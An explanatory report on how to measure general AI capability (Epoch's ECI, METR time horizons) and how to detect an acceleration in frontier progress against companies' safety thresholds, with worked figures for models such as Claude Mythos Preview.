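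The match depends on how long "several months" is. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years of progress instead of one. The calculation also assumes that progress in 2024 was as fast as the 2018–2024 average.

Even when both assumptions hold, the two thresholds respond differently to a lasting, moderate speed-up. A company that permanently doubled its rate of progress would gain an extra year of progress every year but never reach the fivefold threshold. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold threshold because it takes more advanced AI to trigger. It is therefore less demanding for companies, and all three have implicitly accepted it as a minimum. This makes it a reasonable basis for an agreement, but it would detect acceleration late.

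### The example of Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues tried their formula on Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's system card. The scores are slightly imprecise, and they come from Anthropic's own version of the index, so they are comparable with each other but not with Epoch AI's public scores.

Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Anthropic had released its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, only 61 days earlier, so the three-month rule pointed to the one before it, Opus 4.5, with a score of 145. The gain was 16 points in 134 days:

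16 / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

For the baseline they took the rise from Claude 3 Opus, with 122 points, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 138. That was also a gain of 16 points, but it took 357 days, a rate of about 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 43.6 / 16.4, or 2.66, well below the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. The first two rows of the table are from Anterola and colleagues, and the third extends their calculation back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

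| Starting model | Gain up to Mythos Preview | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.3 |

Over 134 days, Anthropic's models improved at more than double the baseline rate. Over the 13 months in the last row, they improved only about a quarter faster than the baseline, because the score had risen by only 7 points in the nine months before Opus 4.5. Anthropic's definition covers a year, and on these figures the company had not doubled its rate over that long a period. Mythos Preview scored about 10 points higher than it would have if the score had risen from Opus 4.5's level at the baseline rate. Those 10 points equal roughly seven months of progress at the baseline rate, which is less than the full year of extra progress that both thresholds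 imply.

A shorter window detects a speed-up sooner but makes small errors in the scores matter more. If each of the four scores in the main calculation could be off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. The baseline is also sensitive to error because it depends on only two models. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unusually strong for its time, the baseline is too steep, which makes later progress look too slow by comparison. The proposed method uses a trend line through a company's scores, which would be more robust than the two-point shortcut in the example.

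The choice of release date adds another uncertainty. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date would raise the ratio from 2.7 to about 3.9, though this exaggerates the speed if staff also had Opus 4.5 before its release. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models from when they become available internally, partly because a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold.

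Their test also has a built-in delay. Mythos Preview could not have helped with the research that produced it, so its score reflects the help earlier models gave. If Mythos Preview speeds up research, the effect will appear only in its successors' scores.

With a multiple of 2 and the same 134-day window, Mythos Preview would have passed the numerical test, and the verdict would have depended on what caused the acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged that the gains were above its previous trend, but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold. Anterola and colleagues accept that their test matches the companies' policies only if AI caused the acceleration. They add that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause.

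### Why the baseline should stay fixed

Suppose a company's yearly gain on a capability index grows by half every year. The table compares each year's gain with three possible baselines.

| Year | Gain in points | Ratio to year 0 | Ratio to the average of all earlier years | Ratio to the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
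| 3 | 54 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Measured against the fixed baseline of year 0, the company's progress is more than twice as fast in year 2 and more than five times as fast in year 4. An evaluator who compared each year only with the previous one would find a ratio of 1.5 every time and never raise an alarm. Using the average of all earlier years as the baseline would delay the measured doubling by a year and halve the final ratio. Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on a fixed baseline period.

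The choice of baseline period remains open. The years 2018–2024 contain more data, which allows a more precise estimate. Using 2024 alone gives a steeper baseline if progress had already sped up by then, as Epoch AI's measurements suggest. If the rate in 2024 was 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, then five times the 2024 rate is 7.5 times that average.

Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023, so a baseline from 2018 would have to come from the whole industry. But a company that was only catching up with its competitors could appear to accelerate dramatically against that baseline. Anterola and colleagues mainly use each company's own trend, because they want to know how AI affects progress within that company.

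A fixed baseline also becomes outdated. If larger computing budgets doubled the rate of progress in one year and the rate then held steady, every later year would still count as twice as fast as the baseline. Anthropic's comparison with a world without AI help avoids this in principle, since the imagined world can have the larger budgets too.

But Anthropic's comparison can also drift, because someone has to decide when AI's contribution to research became significant. Suppose that AI caused all of the acceleration in the table, from year 1 onwards, but the company considered its contribution significant only from year 3. The company would then count 36 points a year, instead of 16, as the fastest past rate without AI, and the required rate would be 72 instead of 32. It would cross Anthropic's threshold in year 4, two years later than it should have.

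## How can general capability be measured on one scale?

Researchers put general capability on one scale by combining scores from many benchmarks and adjusting for how hard each benchmark is. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anterola and colleagues chose for their proposed threshold, works this way. The main alternative is METR's time horizon, and the two measures mostly agree. Both became less precise for the best models in 2026, as those models solved most of the hardest tasks.

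### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 is better than o1, but both would get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading.

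Models now pass through a benchmark's useful range very quickly. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88% on a revised version of that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

### Building the index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty. Chess ratings work similarly, since both players and puzzles can have them. Each benchmark also has a slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The three numbers predict a score:

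score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

If a model's capability is 0.5 above the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 2, its score is sigmoid(1), or 73%. The table shows how scores on this benchmark, and on an easier and a harder one with the same slope, change when capability rises by 0.55, which is about a year's progress at the industry's frontier.

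| Benchmark | Score before | Score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units harder | 4.7% | 13% |
| Well matched to the model | 73% | 89% |
| 2 units easier | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The model's capability improved by the same amount in every row, but its score on the easy benchmark rose by only half a percentage point, which a few faulty questions could hide.

The equation can also be used in reverse, to estimate capability, difficulty and slope from scores, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model A scores 73% on it, so its capability is 1, and model B scores 88%, so its capability is 2. On a harder benchmark, A scores 12% and B scores 50%. B's score puts the harder benchmark's difficulty at 2, and the gap between the two scores gives it a slope of 2. Model C was tested only on the harder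 benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is 3. A weak model that was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50% has capability 0, so C is three units more capable, although the two share no benchmark.

Real scores are too noisy to work through one at a time like this, so Ho and colleagues fitted them all together. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models connect poorly to the rest. A standard least-squares program then took a few seconds to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

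The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. When they fixed a different benchmark instead, the estimates changed very little.

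The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume that capability rises steadily. The industry's frontier still rose by an average of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit places GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

### The public scale

Epoch AI updates the index and publishes it in more convenient units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were about 0.84 apart in the original units, so one original unit is roughly 24 public points, and 0.55 original units a year is about 13 points a year. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

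The table shows some of the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
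| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on that date, shortly before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out. The interval around its score covers about half a year of progress at the recent pace. GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6) scored too close to it for the index to rank the three reliably. If the trend since late 2024 continued, a new frontier model in early December would score about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175.

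The September data include no score for Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can score a model only if they have enough benchmark results for it, which is one reason Anthropic keeps its own version of the index.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper's main measure is a model's 50% horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. When an AI agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

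METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = sigmoid(slope × (log of time horizon − log of human time))

This has the same form as the index equation, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores of other models.

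A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, because a program has to be able to score them. METR compares the human times used to measure task length to those of a new hire who does not know the project.

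To see whether the two measures agree, Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the remainder for checking. The R² was 0.85, which means that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. Single benchmarks did worse in general, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. The resulting formula, in minutes, is

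time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5, it gives a horizon of about three hours, which is roughly right. It also implies that the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or 4.5 public points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is about 5 points.

The correlation of 0.85 is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because both measures rise over time and any two measures that do so will correlate. It does not show that they would both show the same change of pace over a few months.

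### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

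The new collection was soon nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A METR employee guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons on such software tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that colleagues could make new tasks fast enough to measure this.

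In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

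Human times for longer tasks involve more guesswork, because few people will spend weeks on a test. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), estimates how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

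If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, but their growth rate is unaffected, so the error doesn't interfere with detecting acceleration. An error that varied with task length would affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is.

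The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of the time horizon or the ECI predict, and that the gap is growing. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. METR already warns that its agents do worse on messy tasks, but if the gap is growing, the benchmark trend would overstate both how capable AI is at useful work and how quickly it is improving.

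### Does capability have a natural unit?

Any claim of acceleration depends on what makes two gains in capability equal. This is much less clear than it is for weight, where an added kilogram is the same amount at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

In the index, equal gains multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a gain of 0.55 triples the odds, whether the model starts at 4.7% or at 73%. This is a reasonable convention, but the data do not require it. Suppose that someone replaces every capability and difficulty with its exponential, so that 1 becomes 2.7 and 2 becomes 7.4. The equation turns into

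score = 1 / (1 + (new difficulty / new capability)^slope)

and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But a steady gain of 0.55 a year on the old scale now multiplies capability by 1.73 every year, so the straight line bends upward, as Company A's task lengths did. No benchmark result could show which of the two scales is right.

Ho and colleagues accept that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means. They suggest comparing differences in capability with familiar ones, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and note that many uses of the index need no further interpretation. Epoch AI treats its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, and that only relative changes in the slope of the trend are meaningful.

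Even relative changes in the rate of progress depend on the scale if they happen gradually. A slow bend in the trend over three years, for example, can disappear when the scale changes. Sudden changes are less of a problem, because switching to another smooth scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor. If the rate of progress doubles overnight on one smooth scale, it doubles on all of them. This favours looking for a sudden break in the trend, although evaluators have to estimate the slopes from months or years of data on each side, and over such periods the choice of scale matters again.

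The sigmoid shape of the curve is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line predicted held-out scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the sigmoid. This suggests that the index does not depend much on the choice of a sigmoid, but the data also can't confirm that the sigmoid is correct.

Hours are an uneven scale for AI capability, although they look like a more natural unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard steps for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than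 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons therefore probably grew faster than the underlying ability between GPT-4 and o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 30 minutes for o1-mini.

### One number for uneven models

Two models with the same overall score can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing models' actual benchmark scores with the ones their equation predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. An earlier analysis by Greg Burnham, using nearly the same data, found that two numbers explain most of the differences between models. One is close to the index, and he called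 the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The authors reply that a single number still predicts most results, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as expected for a model with a general score of 160. If a company's models improved only at the skills that AI research needs, these separate indexes would show it more clearly than the general one.

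### Who chooses the tests?

Benchmark designers tend to write questions that current models get wrong, and Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. This selection could distort the trend, because it makes current models look weak and the next generation may then seem to improve sharply. Designers also like questions that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on those questions. Ho and colleagues think their own collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

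They checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random and repeating the fit 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on any small group of benchmarks. But this test can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks for which at least one major developer had published results with ten for which none had. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large. But with so few benchmarks, the check would probably have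 missed a moderate amount of such training.

Developers can also publish only their good results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to let users define a subset of the benchmarks, which would help people who disagree with Epoch AI's selection.

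How a test is run can matter as much as which test is chosen. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. Epoch AI runs its own tests consistently, but the results it collects from elsewhere come from many different set-ups. Where a model had several results on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues took the highest, so a better set-up can raise the index even when the model has not changed.

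### Too few hard tests

The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is twice as wide as the one for o3. Some of the difference arises because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, which leaves the estimates for models close to it little room to vary. But a shortage of hard tests would also widen the interval. When a model gets nearly everything right, its scores show that its ability exceeds the benchmarks' difficulty, but not by how much. The fit's penalty on extreme values would then tend to lower the model's estimated capability, which could hide an acceleration at the frontier.

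New benchmarks take time to become useful for comparing models. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because almost every model so far has scored near zero, where the curve relating capability to score is flat. The estimates improve once several models reach the middle of the curve. Epoch AI re-estimates all the models' capability scores together whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. An apparent jump in the latest two or three models may therefore shrink or grow over the following months.

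Some tests can still separate the newest models. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC-AGI-3 could also separate models in September, at least with the standard software, but every frontier model tested when the benchmark launched had scored below 1%.

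## How is a change of speed detected in a capability trend?

Evaluators look for a change of speed by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models and comparing the slopes on either side of the bend. This method is easy, but it raises many false alarms because new frontier models are rare and their scores are uncertain. On the data so far, measured progress sped up in 2024, probably by a factor of 1.3 to 3, most likely because reasoning models arrived.

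### The breakpoint test

Ho and colleagues proposed a test for acceleration along with their index. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the industry's frontier models.
2. Fit a line to their scores over time, and let the line change slope once. The date of the change is the breakpoint, and the program picks whichever date gives the best fit.
3. Divide the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it. The result is the slope ratio.
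4. Report an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold, which Ho and colleagues set at 2.

Epoch AI later used a version in which the two parts of the line have to meet:

score = a + b × time + c × max(0, time − breakpoint)

Up to the breakpoint, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After it, the slope is b + c, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, leaving out dates near either end of the period, and kept the one whose fit had the smallest total squared error.

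The test uses only the 17 models that set a record, out of an initial 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. The scores below are the ones Epoch AI had calculated by the end of 2025, so some differ slightly from its later figures.

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 |
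| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 144.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
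| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

Keeping only the models that set records discards data, and it can also distort the trend. A model is more likely to set a record if luck raised its score, and the largest lucky boost tends to be bigger among many models than among a few. If companies release more models each year, the trend in records can therefore steepen slightly even when the typical model improves no faster than before.

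### Why a bend always improves the fit

A straight line is a bent line with c = 0, so the best bent line fits at least as well as the best straight one. With noisy scores it always fits better, because the bend can fit some of the noise. A better fit is evidence of acceleration only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

The usual remedy is to penalize the extra flexibility. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) add the error of a fit to a penalty for every number the fit estimates, and lower totals are better. A straight line has two such numbers and Epoch AI's bent line has four. On the 17 records, bending the line reduced the error part by about 9. The penalty for the two extra numbers is 4 under AIC and about 5.7 under BIC, so the bent line had the lower total under both. Epoch AI converts the BIC result into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means that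 the scores are nearly six times as probable under a bent trend as under a straight one.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the frontier data, so that some models dropped out and others counted more than once. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%.

Both checks are more lenient than they look. The penalty counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although the program searched thousands of dates for the one that fit best. An apparent bend is much more likely to arise by chance somewhere in four years than on a date chosen in advance. The resampling shows that the bend doesn't depend on one or two models, but not how often a steady trend would produce a similar bend. Estimating that requires simulating steady trends and running the test on them.

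### How often the test errs

Ho and colleagues did this with simulated data. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years. Their true capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then, for instance, twice as fast. The 30 benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The program estimates the capabilities from the remaining scores, as it would for real models, before it tests for a bend.

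The test detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when noise was moderate and all the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average with four times the baseline noise as with half the baseline. It was also 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The size of the acceleration had little effect on how soon the test detected it, which surprised Ho and colleagues. The test detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. One possible reason is that most of the delay is spent waiting for enough new models to estimate a slope. In the eightfold case, the simulation may also have discarded many scores as too high, because the models improved much faster while the benchmarks got harder at the same rate as before.

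Real evaluators would probably need more than three months to detect a speed-up. The invented models all lie close to the trend, with a typical error worth about a month of progress, whereas most real models are far behind the frontier and contribute nothing to the test. From April 2024 to November 2025, a new record-setter arrived about every two months, so evaluators would have only one or two new ones three months after a speed-up. If progress had doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the frontier would then be about 4 points above the old trend. That is not much more than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which for Claude Fable 5 is about 3 points in either direction.

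When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the test falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the observation period.

One score that is too high by chance can look like an acceleration. Suppose that a frontier model arrives every three months and gains 4 points on its predecessor, but the latest one scores 5 points too high. Its measured gain is then 9 points. A line that bends at the previous model fits the data perfectly and has a slope ratio of 2.25, which is above the threshold. Epoch AI excludes breakpoints near the end of the data, which prevents the worst cases, but two or three such scores in a row can have the same effect.

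### What an alarm is worth

The chance that a given alarm is false depends on how common real accelerations are, as well as on the false-alarm rate. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the test would detect a real doubling 90% of the time. The 90% figure is an assumption, because Ho and colleagues reported delays rather than detection rates.

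Of 1,000 such situations, 100 would be real accelerations, and the test would detect 90 of them. At the average false-alarm rate of 38%, it would also raise 342 false alarms in the other 900. Only 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be real.

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of acceleration if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

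An alarm at the average rate therefore raises the evaluator's estimate from 10% to 21%, which justifies little more than further investigation. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test in this way, together with other evidence. An evaluator who started at 50%, having other reasons to expect an acceleration, would be at 70% after an alarm. The absence of an alarm would be more informative than an alarm if the detection rate really were as high as 90%.

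Running the test repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm further. If an evaluator tested two independent sets of data from a steady trend, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 62%. Successive tests of the same trend share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly than this, but it still grows with every release.

If a second measure, the time horizon, also raised an alarm, with the same error rates but independent errors, the chance of a real acceleration would rise from 21% to 38%. It would rise by less if both measures gave more weight to the same kinds of task, because their errors would then not be independent.

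### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues applied the test to real models released since 2023 and found a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and by 0.689 units a year after it. This was the largest change of pace in the data, but the ratio of the two rates, 1.95, fell just short of their threshold for an acceleration. Other estimates of the ratio are somewhat lower.

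| Analysis | Measure | Breakpoint | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data from 2023 | Capability index | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, with older data | Capability index | Mid-2024 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, December 2021 to December 2025 | Capability index | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI | METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |

In Epoch AI's analysis of the index, progress rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, an increase of about 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so a speed-up is likely but its size is very uncertain. The interval for the date of the speed-up is also wide, from March 2023 to August 2024.

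The list of record-setters helps to explain why. Only six came before the breakpoint, and four of those appeared within about three months of each other. A straight line from Gopher to GPT-4 Turbo rises by 9.9 points a year, but one starting at GPT-3.5, three months after Gopher, rises by only 4.2. Between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 3 Pro the rate was 16.6, so progress became 1.7 or 4 times as fast, depending on the starting model. A fitted line is steadier than these comparisons because it uses all the models, but the scores of the oldest ones are very rough. Megatron-Turing NLG's interval runs from 94 to 127, and those 33 points are more than the whole rise from GPT-3.5 to o3.

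The fitted breakpoint is hard to attribute to reasoning models because it comes five months before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. That release date is just outside the breakpoint's interval. The requirement that the two lines meet could partly explain the gap. If capability jumped in September and then rose faster, a continuous line could not reproduce the jump and would have to steepen earlier. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5, a jump of about 3 points would be enough to move the breakpoint back by five months.

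But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had already scored 5 points more than GPT-4 Turbo in May. Developers may have been using more reinforcement learning before they released models that wrote out their reasoning, in which case the acceleration began before September.

### Eight curves compared

Epoch AI's first analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one, so it did not test whether progress had sped up smoothly, without a breakpoint. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter standard, comparing eight curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it.

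The simplest curve was a straight line. The second was a line with at most one bend, which the program added only if BIC favoured it. The third fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The remaining five steepened gradually, from a line with a slight logarithmic upward curve, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

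For the capability index, the program first fitted all eight curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and recorded how far each curve missed the later scores. It then added the next model and repeated both steps. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Ranking them this way removes the automatic advantage of a curve with a bend, because a curve that bends to fit noise in the old data will usually predict the new data badly.

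Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. It also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each. In one, it filled in a value for every day between record-setting models so that a burst of frequent releases could not look like faster progress.

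There was strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On any single measure, however, several of the gradually steepening curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI checked the rankings by repeating them with some data left out, but this check was approximate and not a formal significance test.

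Dividing models into reasoning and non-reasoning types can explain results that dividing them by date cannot. GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model from February 2025, scored 137 on the index, 5 points less than o1 had two months earlier. But a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to draw this distinction. Dividing by type is therefore a good way to explain an acceleration after the fact but a poor way to detect the next one, which may have a different cause.

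A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. The data also cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a change.

### What kind of speed-up was it?

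These results have at least three possible interpretations: AI progress sped up in general, reasoning models caused a one-time shift, or the gains were largely limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Three measures built in different ways all show an acceleration, which suggests that it is general. The evidence would be stronger if they covered more kinds of work, since, as Epoch AI points out, all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The index may also have changed along with the models. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the scales used for AI progress, notes that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If those benchmarks shifted what the index measures towards reasoning, the scores of models that were especially good at reasoning would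 rise faster than their overall capability.

The essay offers some evidence for this, though it calls that evidence far from conclusive. In the fitted index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so a given gain in capability changes their scores more. The ratio rises to about 2 without the penalty that Ho and colleagues placed on extreme values. One would expect this pattern if newer tests favoured the new models' strengths, but it could also mean that newer benchmarks contain questions of more uniform difficulty.

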